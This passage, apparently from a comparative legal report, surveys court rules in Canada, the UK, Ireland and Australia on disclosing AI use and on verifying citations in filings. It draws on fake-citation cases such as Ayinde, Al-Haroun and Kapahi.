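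Davidson (2023) reports in *Manitoba Court of King's Bench issues AI directive* that Chief Justice Glenn Joyal meant the direction to cover traditional AI, which performs set tasks, as well as generative AI. On that reading, the direction covers ordinary legal databases, as Judge Lindsay's rule in New York arguably does. Joyal also expected a judicial officer to decide, after each disclosure, whether the use was permissible, verifiable and reliable. He said he could not yet tell which uses were permissible, so a lawyer who disclosed AI use was inviting a ruling without a written standard to guide it.

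The Supreme Court of Yukon issued a two-paragraph direction three days later that also required parties to state how they had used AI. Chief Justice Suzanne Duncan gave it a narrower purpose, explaining in Law360's *Chief justice says disclosure directive aims at generative AI-aided legal research, submissions* that the court was concerned with legal research and argument, not Grammarly or spell check.

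### The Federal Court's notice

The Federal Court, a national trial court with a heavy load of immigration cases, announced its own disclosure rule on December 20, 2023. Pharma in Brief's *Federal Court notice on use of artificial intelligence in court proceedings* (2024) quotes the original one-sentence sample declaration, which stated that AI "was used to generate content in this document". The court's AI working group then raised questions about when filers needed to declare AI use. E-TIPS Newsletter's *Humans update Federal Court practice notice regarding use of AI* reports that the court revised the notice to answer them. The revised notice, the Federal Court's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), is dated May 7, 2024.

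The notice requires a declaration for material prepared for litigation and submitted to the court if it contains content "created or generated directly by AI". This applies whether the filer copied the words from a chatbot's website or a program inserted them into the document. A filer who asks AI to criticise a draft, considers its suggestions and makes the changes by hand does not need to make a declaration. The general test is whether AI's role "resembles that of a co-author".

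The declaration goes in the first paragraph of the document. It can refer to the whole document or only to certain paragraphs, such as paragraphs 20 to 30 in the sample. Identifying the paragraphs lets an opponent go straight to the AI-written argument. But the declaration contains no promise that anyone checked them. The notice only "urges" filers to verify AI content and tells them to take their law from reliable sources such as CanLII, a free public database of Canadian law. It sets no penalty for leaving the declaration out.

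Voice recognition, document editing and other software that cannot generate new content are exempt. Records that tribunals certify and send to the court are also exempt. Expert reports are exempt because the court expects experts to disclose AI use when they describe their methods. A lawyer who takes over a case may not know how the previous lawyer wrote the documents. Under the notice, the new lawyer should make their best efforts to find out, and should declare any material they have reason to believe may contain AI content.

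The court promises that a declaration will not, "in and of itself", lead to an adverse inference, which is a conclusion a court draws against a party from something the party did or admitted. This promise is fairly narrow, because whoever signs the document is still responsible for any false citation in it, and the declaration is meant to alert the judge and the other side. Justice Alan Diner, who chairs the court's technology committee, has said he hopes opposing counsel will do most of the checking. Filers who honestly declare AI use therefore avoid a penalty for declaring it, but their readers will be more suspicious of the filing.

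The 2024 notice still seems to be current. Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators* notes that the Federal Court's consolidated practice guidelines of June 2025 refer back to it. The court's AI page, *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also refers to it.

### Justice Diner's test

By November 2024 the Federal Court had received only two declarations, so it posted YouTube videos explaining when to file one. In the English video, Diner suggested that filers ask themselves, "Is AI doing something that I would have previously done myself?" He suggested that lawyers also ask whether they would once have given the task to an associate or a student. Schmitz (2024) reported in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* how Diner applied the test to common uses of AI.

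| Use of AI | Declaration? | Diner's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Asking generative AI for the leading cases | Yes, even if a person confirms that the cases exist | AI generated the content; checking it is a separate duty |
| Pasting AI text into a submission | Yes, for the parts pasted | AI is a co-author of those parts |
| Translating into English or French | Yes, unless the filer did the translation and used AI only for minor touch-ups | AI is a co-author of the translation |
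| Checking grammar and spelling | No | The filer wrote the content |

Diner's question is too broad if taken literally. It would cover spell checkers, since most people used to correct their own spelling. His answers make more sense as applications of the notice's co-author test.

His answer about leading cases matters most for reliability, given what happened in *Mata*, and it settles the question about research that Judge Broderick's rule leaves open. But the text of the notice supports this answer less clearly. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for cases, reads them on CanLII and writes about them without further AI help. The document's only AI content is then the choice of cases, and the notice exempts AI that merely provides "recommendations". A lawyer who had read the notice but not seen the video could reasonably decide not to declare the AI use.

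Diner also said that the rule does not apply to legal research software. That exception was clearer before legal databases added generative assistants. Since the notice applies to generated content from any source, it is safer to treat these assistants' answers like ChatGPT's.

Someone who writes an argument in French, checks every case and uses AI to translate the argument into English must declare that use, although the translation adds little risk of an invented case. The declaration would look the same as one from a filer who had a chatbot write the whole argument. The Federal Court's own translators use AI tools with human quality control, and the court discloses this on its AI page, as it asks litigants to do in their filings.

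### Ontario's certificate

Ontario, like Florida, uses a general citation certificate. The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 384/24* (2024) added it to the province's Rules of Civil Procedure, effective December 1, 2024. The certificate applies to the factum, the written argument a party files before a hearing. The signer must certify that they are "satisfied as to the authenticity of every authority cited in the factum".

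Under the regulation, an authority counts as authentic, unless there is evidence to the contrary, if it appears on CanLII, on a court or government website, or in a commercial publisher's collection of decisions. A lawyer who finds every case on CanLII can therefore sign. The certificate is weak because it requires only that the signer be "satisfied" that the authorities are authentic, which is a state of mind, so Schwartz could have signed it honestly.

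The original wording also did not cover false quotations. Hull & Hull's *Real Authorities, Inaccurate Quotations* (2026) discusses *Kapahi Real Estate Inc. v. Elite Real Estate Club of Toronto Inc.*, in which a lawyer's reply factum attributed made-up passages to real cases. The lawyer denied using AI and blamed carelessness and misreading. He had left the certificate out of the factum, but he could have signed it truthfully because the cases were authentic. If he did not use AI, the Federal Court's rule would not have required him to declare anything.

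The certificate now covers this kind of error. Ontario's *O. Reg. 275/26*, in force since September 1, 2026, requires the signer to be satisfied that every authority is authentic and that every quotation "accurately reproduces the text of the authority". Unlike the Tenth Circuit's new rule, the certificate still does not cover misstated holdings.

The party's lawyer signs the certificate, or someone the lawyer has specifically authorised signs on the lawyer's behalf. A firm can therefore have whoever looked up the cases sign, since that person is best placed to know whether they exist. Self-represented litigants sign for themselves. They already had to meet the same requirements as lawyers, and the Ontario Bar Association's *Amendments to Rules of Civil Procedure (O. Reg. 275/26)* (2026) explains that the new wording should make more of them aware of this.

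Expert witnesses sign a similar certificate in their reports. It covers documents and records as well as legal authorities, and since September it has covered quotations too. Unlike lawyers writing factums, experts who doubt that a source is authentic can leave it out of the certificate, but they must explain their doubts.

Hull & Hull's *Artificial Intelligence and the Consolidated Civil Practice Directions* (2026) reports that Ontario's Superior Court also requires filers to link their authorities to public sources such as CanLII where they can. Linking may well prevent more errors than signing the certificate, because a person has to find a case to link to it. The court warns that it will not tolerate inadvertence, and that lawyers can be responsible for AI output even if somebody else used the tool. Its possible responses include costs, dismissal of the case, contempt proceedings and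 referral to the lawyers' regulator. The certificate had been in force for about five months when an Ontario judge admonished a lawyer over fake citations in *Ko v. Li*.

### Disclosure and verification together

The Supreme Court of Yukon added a certificate to its disclosure rule on June 2, 2026. Its *Conditions on use of generative AI in written and oral representations* (2026) requires the certificate in every pleading, notice of application, response and outline. Ontario's rule covers far fewer documents. Every filer must sign the Yukon certificate, which doesn't mention whether they used AI. Filers who don't comply may have to pay costs personally.

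Yukon's direction says that the certificate covers "every authority and legal principle", but the form for most documents mentions only legislation and legal principles, and only the form for outlines mentions cases. A lawyer who cites a fake case in a notice of application might therefore sign the prescribed words without certifying that the case is real. It is also unclear what makes a legal principle "authentic". If it means that the principle is stated correctly, Yukon's certificate covers misstated holdings, which Ontario's does not.

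The 2023 disclosure rule is probably still in effect, but the new direction does not mention disclosure, so a filer who reads only that document could assume that the rule was replaced. The Supreme Court of Yukon's *Index* (2026), updated on July 21, lists both directions and marks neither as out of effect, although it marks several others that way. Every filer has to sign the certificate, and those who used AI for research or argument should therefore disclose that use as well.

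The Ontario Land Tribunal, which decides planning and development disputes, requires only AI users to make a declaration, which covers both their use of AI and the authenticity of the authorities they cite. Its *Practice Direction on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Tribunal Proceedings* applies to hearing events starting on or after March 30, 2026. If a document contains AI-generated content, its first paragraph must say so and name an individual who "reviewed and verified" that content and the authenticity of all the authorities cited, including those found without AI. Mondaq's *New practice notice for the Trademarks Opposition Board* quotes almost the same wording from that federal board, which requires the party or its trademark agent to do the verifying.

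The tribunal adopts the Federal Court's exemption for AI that only suggests changes, along with its assurance about adverse inferences, but it also sets out penalties. It can strike inaccurate AI-generated material and order costs against someone who makes a false declaration or omits a required one. The Ontario Land Tribunal's *AI Practice Direction*, a set of frequently asked questions, states that when someone suspects undeclared AI use, the tribunal member decides whether AI produced the document, with input from the parties, and must hear from them before striking anything. The *AI Practice Direction* does not explain how a member would determine whether AI produced a document.

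Nobody has to swear that they did not use AI. People who have already filed AI-generated documents for a hearing that the direction covers should add a supplemental declaration. The rule applies to witnesses as well as parties and may extend to architectural renderings and other images. The tribunal's staff cannot advise people who are unsure whether they need to declare, and the published answer is that declaring "may be prudent". That encourages the kind of blanket declaration that many American firms already use.

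### How common these rules are

Most Canadian courts and tribunals have no AI policy. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use*, found none at 167 of the 249 bodies he searched as of July 2026. The other 82 had rules or guidance for the people appearing before them. Nineteen of these required disclosure and six prohibited some use of AI. The Canada Industrial Relations Board did both, requiring a declaration and barring AI-generated witness statements and affidavits. The survey came out before Ontario extended its certificate to quotations.

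Macintosh Zheng notes that at more than 90% of these bodies, a party can prepare an entire case with AI and never have to tell anyone. That figure counts a small tribunal the same as the Federal Court, which expected about 24,000 applications in 2024, so it is a poor guide to the share of Canadian filings that a disclosure rule covers. The legal magazine Canadian Lawyer separately counted 21 courts with guidelines for lawyers and litigants. The gap between 21 and 82 is probably due mostly to tribunals, which only the larger count includes.

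Warnings are the largest group of policies and include those of the superior courts of Alberta, Quebec and Nova Scotia. Saskatchewan's main trial court, the Court of King's Bench, goes further. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Submissions* (2026), in effect since January 1, requires people who use AI to check that citations are real, that quotations are accurate and that AI summaries reflect their sources. Ontario's certificate doesn't include the check on summaries. But Saskatchewan doesn't require a signature, so a judge there has no signed statement to hold against someone who skipped the checks.

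Disclosure rules also vary in how much they require. The Saskatchewan Labour Relations Board asks for one sentence saying that the party used AI, while the Alberta Utilities Commission asks which paragraphs AI affected and how. In British Columbia's Provincial Court, parties have to disclose AI use only if the judge asks.

None of the six prohibitions stops anyone from using AI for legal research. Some are meant to keep evidence genuine, such as the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal's ban on evidence created or altered by AI. Others protect confidential information, such as the rule at the province's Health Professions Review Board that forbids parties to put any part of the case record into an AI tool. These bans address real dangers, but they don't address fabricated citations.

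Macintosh Zheng recommends combining disclosure, a promise of no adverse inference and practical instructions for checking. The Social Security Tribunal already tells parties to search for each case in a legal database and warns that a case they can't find may not exist. These instructions are more useful to a self-represented litigant than an order to "verify". He also wants policies to explain what filers should do when they discover their own mistakes. Almost none do, but British Columbia's Property Assessment Appeal Board tells parties to correct the record as soon as they find an error.

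## United Kingdom: professional duties first, new requirements since

The civil courts of England and Wales have no general rule that makes lawyers disclose AI use or certify their citations. They rely on the duties lawyers already owe the court, as the Fifth Circuit decided to do. An official advisory body has proposed declarations for witnesses and experts, but not for lawyers' own arguments. Northern Ireland, which has separate courts, will impose new requirements in January 2027.

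### Why lawyers need not mention AI

English judges work from guidance that the judiciary last revised in October 2025. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) quotes the main passage, which states that a lawyer who uses AI responsibly has no reason to mention doing so, although this depends on the context.

The guidance starts from lawyers' responsibility for whatever they put before the court. Professional codes forbid barristers, who mostly argue cases, and solicitors, who mostly prepare them, from misleading a court or advancing a point that is not properly arguable. A lawyer who relies on an invented case breaches those duties whether a chatbot or a trainee supplied it. On this view, a judge who is told that software helped with a document still does not know whether the lawyer checked it.

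Under the guidance, judges can still ask lawyers to confirm that they independently verified AI-assisted research, which may sometimes be necessary until lawyers get used to the technology. If a self-represented litigant seems to have used a chatbot, the judge should ask what checks the litigant made and explain that the litigant is responsible for the result. But a judge will ask only if something in the document looks odd, and an invented case may go unnoticed if it is plausible and cited for an uncontroversial point.

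### *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*

On June 6, 2025, two High Court judges, Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson, ruled on two fake-citation cases together in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). Frederick Ayinde had brought a judicial review, a claim that a public body acted unlawfully, against a London council. His lawyers cited five fake authorities, according to *The insider* (Regan, 2025). The barrister who cited them denied using AI and, as Mosby notes in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, could not explain them to the court's satisfaction. The first judge to deal with the problem made a wasted costs order, which required her and the solicitors, Haringey Law Centre, to pay some of the council's costs themselves.

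Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank and a related company in the Commercial Court. He had researched the law with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on that research without checking it. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and many of the others misdescribed the authorities they cited.

Mr Justice Linden referred both cases to Sharp, the President of the King's Bench Division, on May 12, according to her order in *Alharoun v Qatar National Bank* (2025). He used the *Hamid* procedure, named after an earlier case, through which the court calls lawyers to account for breaching their duties to it. The hearing on May 23 focused on whether to start contempt proceedings, according to *Judgment handed down in "fake cases" judicial review* (2025), a statement by the law centre's solicitors, Kingsley Napley.

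According to the judgment, a court can publicly admonish a lawyer who presents false material, make a costs or wasted costs order, strike out the case or refer the lawyer to a regulator. In the worst cases, it can begin contempt proceedings, which can end in prison, or refer the matter to the police. Even without an AI rule, an English judge therefore has at least as many ways to punish a fake citation as an American judge has under Rule 11.

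The court concluded that the barrister in *Ayinde* had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and falsely denied it. Either would be enough for contempt, but the judges decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior, and warned that their decision was not a precedent. They referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators.

A disclosure rule would probably not have caught either problem. The barrister denied using AI even when a court was considering contempt, so she probably would not have declared it in the original document. Al-Haroun's solicitor could have made an accurate declaration only by asking how his client had done the research, and if he had asked, he might also have looked up the cases. A certificate that every authority exists would have been false in both matters, whatever the lawyers knew about the software, and anyone who checked the citations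 before signing it would have found the fakes within an hour.

Sharp did not think more guidance would solve the problem. She called on managing partners of law firms and heads of chambers, the shared offices from which self-employed barristers work, to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understood their duties when using AI. At future hearings of this kind, the court would ask whether they had done so. This puts pressure on people who can require a check before a document is filed. But the court did not specify the measures, so a head of chambers cannot know in advance whether an annual training session, for example, is enough.

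### Different treatment for arguments and evidence

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil justice system in England and Wales, agreed in January 2025 to set up a working group on whether lawyers needed court rules about AI (see its page *Use of AI in preparing court documents*). The group published its interim report on February 17, 2026, with different proposals for lawyers' arguments and for evidence.

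The group proposed no new requirements for statements of case, in which each side sets out its claim or defence, or for skeleton arguments, which outline the legal submissions. These documents need only name the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for them. The group reasoned that a declaration rule would have to specify which uses of AI count, and that AI is becoming so common in legal software that it may soon be hard to tell when anyone has used it. Its members disagreed about whether legal research software should concern them. The group also expected declarations to lead to more questions for the court and more delay, and thought that naming the tool might suggest that it, rather than the lawyer, was responsible for the content.

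These are good arguments against a disclosure rule, and the New York orders that distinguish "preparation" from "drafting" illustrate the first. They are much weaker against a general citation certificate like Ontario's, which applies whether or not anyone used AI. The consultation gave respondents two options for lawyers' documents, no further rule or a declaration of AI use, so it did not directly test support for a certificate. The group also took only what it called "a very brief look" at other countries, describing what their rules required but offering no evidence on whether filings had improved. Naming a responsible lawyer is a modest safeguard, since the courts in *Ayinde* easily identified who was responsible.

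Witness statements are harder to check than citations, because nobody can look up what a witness remembered before a chatbot reworded the account. Under English procedure, a statement should already be in the witness's own words where practicable. In the Business and Property Courts, which handle commercial disputes, a lawyer who drafts a trial statement must also keep to the record of what the witness said and sign a certificate.

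The working group wanted lawyers in those courts to also declare that AI had not generated the statement's content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. It proposed the same declaration for trial statements prepared by lawyers in other civil courts. Automatic transcription would still be acceptable. For statements used at hearings before trial, a responsible lawyer's name would again be enough.

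Expert witnesses would have to explain any AI use beyond administrative tasks such as transcription, and identify the tools. The interim report cites a 2025 survey of 525 experts, 20% of whom had used AI in that role. The group did not propose requiring experts to declare that they had not used AI, because they may have good reasons to use it in their analysis. However, opposing parties need to know about that use to test the analysis.

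### Responses and final report

The consultation closed in April 2026. The council reported in July that respondents largely agreed existing professional duties were sufficient for lawyers' documents, according to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026).

They disagreed about witness statements. Some feared that AI would reshape or embellish evidence without anyone noticing. The working group said these worries were not entirely new, and that cross-examination and the statement of truth, in which a witness vouches for the contents, might already deal with them. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* reported that the group was still considering whether disclosure would "enhance, rather than complicate" the administration of justice.

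The final report, dated October 29, 2026, recommended that witnesses of fact be required to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports that the group said it was concerned about the result of the AI use rather than the use itself. Experts would make a declaration detailed enough for the court and the other side to test their evidence.

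"Influenced" is a broad word that clearly covers a witness who lets a chatbot rewrite an account of a meeting. It might also cover a witness who asks a chatbot what happened on the day in question, reads the answer and then writes the statement unaided. The second witness may well sign the declaration in good faith, although this use of AI has harmed the evidence more than correcting its grammar would have.

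A declaration on a document also cannot cover how a witness prepares to give oral evidence. In a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court, the only prosecution witness had used AI to prepare for the hearing, and the witness's phone contained cross-examination questions with suggested answers. The trial judge treated this as coaching and stopped the case. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision because the jury could see the AI material and judge the witness's answers for itself. But it wanted witnesses firmly discouraged from preparing this way, and suggested that the bodies responsible for criminal procedure consider regulating it.

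Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* summarises the 15 recommendations in the council's final report. Lawyers would still have no general duty to declare AI use in their arguments or to name their tools. But the council asked for a practice direction that would bring together the courts' existing approach to accuracy and verification and explain the penalties for misuse. It also wanted regulators to consider joint guidance and to include responsible AI use in lawyers' training.

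The recommendations are not yet binding. They are with the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for the civil courts. At least one judge has already instructed experts in line with the council's recommendation, as *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported in November.

The largest gap in the proposals concerns people without lawyers, known as litigants in person. For legal arguments, the proposals rely on professional regulation, which does not bind these litigants, yet they account for 64 of the 100 confirmed or suspected cases in Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. They fell outside the working group's remit, but its interim report suggested that a declaration might at least alert the court to doubtful material, while acknowledging that litigants might ignore the requirement. The final report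 recommends considering guidance for them "as a matter of urgency". Sir Colin Birss, who chaired the group and will soon head civil justice as Master of the Rolls, has separately suggested a strict page limit for litigants setting out their case. This would reduce the amount of AI text judges have to read, but would not prevent fake citations.

### Northern Ireland's direction

Northern Ireland has moved faster. Dame Siobhan Keegan, the Lady Chief Justice, signed Practice Direction 06/2026 on November 23, 2026. From January 6, 2027, it will apply to civil proceedings from the magistrates' courts to the Court of Appeal, including cases already under way (Keers, 2026, *Where the burden falls, Northern Ireland's new AI Practice Direction*). It binds lawyers, litigants in person, witnesses, experts and anyone else who prepares material for the proceedings.

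Northern Ireland's practice direction makes whoever "signs, files, verifies, adopts or relies upon" material responsible for it, even if they used AI. Irish Legal News' *NI: Lady Chief Justice issues practice direction* sets out the main duties. People must independently review and verify anything AI helped to generate before relying on it, and checking it with another AI system is not enough. They should know that AI can hallucinate, reflect bias and expose confidential data. Nobody may put fabricated or deepfake material before the court.

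A court may require a party, lawyer, witness or expert to disclose whether they used AI, how far, and whether anyone verified the output. It can do so when it considers this necessary to dispose of the case fairly or for the proper administration of justice. The direction allows AI use without the court's permission and acknowledges that AI can reduce costs and improve access to justice. If someone breaks the rules, the court may reject a document, exclude evidence, order costs (including wasted costs) or refer a professional to a regulator.

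Asking for disclosure only where it seems necessary avoids blanket declarations, but it relies on the judge or the opponent to become suspicious without a declaration to alert them. Ireland's High Court chose a similar arrangement in a practice direction that McCann FitzGerald's *Practice Direction HC142* (2026) dates to July 29. Irish Legal News' *New practice directions on the use of gen AI in courts* reports that the direction took effect on September 1 and requires verification, with disclosure only when the court directs it.

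| Material | England and Wales: council's recommendations, not in force | Northern Ireland: from January 6, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' pleadings and arguments | No general declaration; existing professional duties | Express duty to verify; disclosure if the court directs |
| Statements by witnesses of fact | Declaration that AI did not generate or influence the substance | New declaration, plus the general duties |
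| Expert reports | Declaration if AI generated or influenced the substance, with enough detail to test it | New declaration, plus the general duties |
| Documents by litigants in person | Guidance to be considered urgently | Same duties as everyone else |

Keers, a barrister, welcomes much of the direction, particularly its acceptance that AI can be useful. He mainly objects to how it distributes the work. People who prepare pleadings and submissions have express duties to verify them, while witnesses and experts must make the new declarations. Litigants in person have the same duties as everyone else but may lack the means to meet them. He wants clearer rules and practical support, especially for those litigants.

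Because of the ban on checking AI with AI, litigants need another way to verify a chatbot's answers. According to the English judicial guidance, a chatbot may be the only advice some litigants get, and they rarely have the skills to verify its answers independently. The court could publish instructions like those of Canada's Social Security Tribunal, with a list of free case-law databases and the steps for looking up a citation, opening the judgment and finding the quoted passage. Litigants would still struggle to judge whether a real case supports their argument, but they should be able to find out when a case doesn't exist.

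### Tribunals and Scotland

The Northern Ireland direction does not apply to tribunals, and the English council's work concerns the civil courts. Tribunals decide most disputes about immigration, employment and tax, and about 60 of the 100 entries in Lee's collection come from them. A new practice direction for the civil courts would therefore leave out tribunals, where much of the known trouble occurs. In the Upper Tribunal's Immigration and Asylum Chamber, any duty on lawyers to confirm that they have checked their authorities would have to come from the chamber's own forms, directions and decisions.

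Scotland also has its own courts and procedural rules, so neither the English proposals nor the Northern Ireland direction applies there. Scottish lawyers have the same basic duty not to mislead the court, and suspect citations have appeared there too. Lee's latest additions include decisions from the Sheriff Appeal Court, which hears appeals from Scotland's local courts, and from the Scottish tax tribunal. Anyone filing in Scotland should check the particular court's practice notes, since following the English approach would be no defence to breaching a Scottish rule.

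## Australia, New Zealand and South Africa: bans on AI evidence, guidance and case law

Australian courts worry more about AI in evidence than in legal argument, but they disagree about how to handle it. New South Wales bans generative AI from witness statements and requires witnesses to declare that it wasn't used. Victoria and the Federal Court of Australia allow AI in evidence with conditions, while Queensland's Supreme Court has a direction that covers only submissions. New Zealand's guidelines leave disclosure to the court's discretion, and South African judges have relied on lawyers' ordinary duties to punish fake citations.

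### The New South Wales practice note

The Supreme Court of New South Wales issued Practice Note SC Gen 23 in November 2024 and amended it shortly before it took effect on February 3, 2025. The amended text applies to lawyers and people representing themselves (NSW Government Gazette, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)*, 2025). Chief Justice Andrew Bell accepts that his court is more cautious than others and says he is "unapologetic about this" (Neilson, *Chief Justice not ready to scrap restrictive GenAI rule*, 2025).

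Nobody may use generative AI to produce the content of an affidavit (a written statement that a witness swears or affirms is true), a witness statement or a character reference. The ban extends to "altering, embellishing, strengthening or diluting or otherwise rephrasing" what a witness says. The English working group later used almost the same words in its own proposal.

AI can still do work that is "merely preparatory". Software could transcribe an interview with a witness and put the events in date order, and a solicitor could then write the affidavit from those materials. Asking the software to write a first draft from the transcript would break the rule, even if the witness read the draft carefully and agreed with all of it.

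Each of these documents must also state that generative AI was not used to generate its content. The court's civil procedure rules now include a corresponding new rule on affidavits, rule 35.3B, according to the legal publisher By Lawyers. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Court user guidelines to support safe use of AI* explains that witnesses make the declaration on oath or affirmation in the revised forms. A knowingly false declaration could therefore lead to a perjury charge. Requiring the declaration in every such document avoids a weakness of the Canadian Federal Court's rule, under which a missing declaration may mean either that the filer didn't use AI or that they had never heard of the rule. But when a solicitor drafts the affidavit, the witness can't easily tell what software the solicitor used, yet must still swear that generative AI didn't produce the content.

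The ban also covers "other material tendered in evidence". Read literally, that would stop a company from tendering an AI-written email that had started the dispute, which the court can hardly have meant. It excused witnesses from making the declaration about attachments not created for the case. For attachments created for the case, a party can ask the court's permission to use AI, but only in exceptional circumstances. The party must name the program and its version, and explain its privacy settings and the expected benefit.

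The rules are less strict for legal argument. Lawyers and litigants may use AI to prepare written submissions, but the author must verify in the body of the document that all citations exist, are accurate and are relevant to the proceedings. The author must do the same for references to affidavits and transcripts. Few of the American or Canadian certificates mention these references, although a chatbot can misquote a transcript as easily as a judgment. The verification is required only where someone used AI, so including it also discloses the use.

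A requirement that citations be "relevant" is weaker than it looks, because a real case about airline liability is relevant to a claim against an airline even if it decided the opposite of what the lawyer says it did. A court might treat such a citation as inaccurate, but the Tenth Circuit's new rule in the United States avoids that dispute because its test is whether the decisions support the submissions.

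AI may help with the checking but may not do all of it. The January amendments, announced in the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *AI Practice Note* (2025), added the word "solely" to the court's ban on verification by AI. A lawyer can therefore use software to pick out doubtful citations, then look them up in a database.

The practice note exempts spelling and grammar correction, transcription, translation and formatting. Someone who uses AI to translate their own argument doesn't have to state this in Sydney, but would have to make a declaration in Canada's Federal Court. Legal research software is also exempt when it uses AI to search legislation, judgments and legal writing. But the note's examples of generative AI include Lexis and Westlaw products, so the exemption seems to cover a database's search function and not the assistant that writes answers from the results. Ordinary search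 engines are exempt only if they return a list of websites without what looks like a personal answer. The exemption therefore doesn't cover someone who reads the AI summary at the top of a results page, though they probably don't realise it.

The verification duty applies to written submissions but not to oral argument. In *May v Costaras* (2025), before the state's Court of Appeal, a litigant without a lawyer acknowledged that she had used AI to prepare her oral argument. Her list of authorities included a case that did not exist. Bell warned in his judgment about this use of AI, but the litigant had no duty under the rule to verify her oral argument.

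Experts need the court's permission before they use generative AI to draft or prepare any part of a report. If they get it, they must identify which parts relied on AI and which program they used, and normally attach a record of their prompts and settings. The other side can then test these details, though the court can waive the record if it would be too bulky. The disadvantage is an extra application, and Representatives of Law Firms Australia told the Victorian commission that the time and cost might be out of proportion to the risk when the expert discloses the use anyway. In some professional negligence and work injury cases, the expert writes the report before or when the claim begins, and the party asks for permission to rely on it at the first directions hearing.

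The note sets no penalties, but the court has others available. Neilson (2024), in *'Not a substitute': Chief Justice responds to criticisms of GenAI ban*, reported that people who used AI to write evidence could face contempt proceedings and have the material thrown out. In his later speech, Bell also mentioned costs orders, compulsory training and referral to a professional body. He said lawyers who have relied on an invented case should promptly tell the court, admit to using AI, apologise unconditionally and propose a way to put it right. In *Mata*, Schwartz and LoDuca did almost none of this until a judge forced them to.

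Reported breaches of the note provide little evidence of whether it works. Hearsay (2025), a Queensland barristers' journal, uses *Gribble v Essential Energy*, a District Court case, to illustrate that New South Wales gives non-lawyers the same AI duties as lawyers. The state's practice note did not apply to a better-known case, *Valu v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs (No 2)*, because it was a federal case. According to Stidston's *NSW Supreme Court's new rules for AI in legal practice*, a lawyer in *Valu* filed submissions citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge referred the lawyer to the New South Wales regulator.

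The Supreme Court's note now also applies in the District and Local Courts. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopted it from the day it took effect, and the Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* (2025) adopted it from January 12, 2026. Both also adopted future amendments, so any change the Supreme Court makes will apply in those courts too.

The note may change. In the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Statement regarding use of Gen AI* (November 2025), Bell invited lawyers to comment on it. A list of Australian court guidance in UNSW's *GenAI use in litigation* (2026) still marked the note as "currently under review" in June. In September, Williams, Roe and colleagues (2026) treated the note's requirements as current in *Learned Friend or just a Large Language Model?* No replacement seems to have appeared since, so filers should follow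 the 2025 text and check the court's website before signing.

### Why evidence gets stricter treatment

Nobody can look up a witness's memory the way they can look up a citation, and the memory can change. One contributor to the Victorian commission's inquiry warned that words suggested to a witness "may infect recollection".

Polished writing can also hide things the court needs to know. The commission heard that AI could make people seem more capable than they are, so nobody notices when a witness with a disability misunderstands a question or needs help. An organisation that works with people with intellectual disabilities was also concerned about victims, for whom telling another person what happened, and later hearing those words in court, can be part of feeling that justice was done.

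In the Australian case *Director of Public Prosecutions v Khan*, Justice Mossop gave little weight to a character reference from the offender's brother because it appeared to come from a program such as ChatGPT. A reference is valuable because its writer chooses what to say, and the judge could not tell whether the brother had done so, although he may have meant every word.

An obvious objection to the bans is that lawyers have always rewritten what witnesses tell them. Representatives of a community legal centre told the commission that they draft affidavits and send them to clients to confirm, so the risk of attributing words to witnesses that aren't their own existed long before chatbots. Victoria's Supreme Court made the same point about clients who speak English as a second language and sign statements full of words they don't understand. Professor Michael Legg replied that lawyers,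 unlike software, owe duties of candour and honesty. That is a good reason to worry about witnesses using a chatbot on their own. The argument is weaker when a lawyer uses AI for a first draft and then goes through it with the witness, because the lawyer still owes those duties.

Cross-examination may reveal that an account is not the witness's own, but not if nobody questions the witness about their affidavit. The risk is greater with character references, since many are not sworn. The commission therefore recommended that anyone giving a witness statement, character reference or similar document verify that it is accurate and represents their own view. They would not have to say whether they used AI.

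Western Australia's Supreme Court has returned to oral evidence in civil cases, after several years in which written statements replaced much of it. Judges there had come to doubt that the statements reflected witnesses' own words. Oral evidence addresses ghostwriting by both lawyers and software, but it takes more hearing time, and a witness can still rehearse with a chatbot beforehand, as one did in the English trial at Lewes.

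The New South Wales ban on AI evidence targets a different kind of unreliability from the fabricated citations that first prompted court rules on AI. Affidavits mostly set out facts and seldom cite cases, so keeping AI out of them does little to reduce fabricated citations. New South Wales relies on its shorter rules about submissions to address those.

### Victoria drops disclosure and keeps verification

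Victoria's Supreme Court issued one of the first sets of Australian guidelines on AI in May 2024, and the state's County Court adopted them that July. The courts encouraged people to check AI text for errors and, where appropriate, to tell the court and the other side about their use of AI. They also encouraged self-represented litigants to name the tool they had used. The guidelines were voluntary, and only 29.1% of the lawyers surveyed in a census by the state's legal regulator said they had read them.

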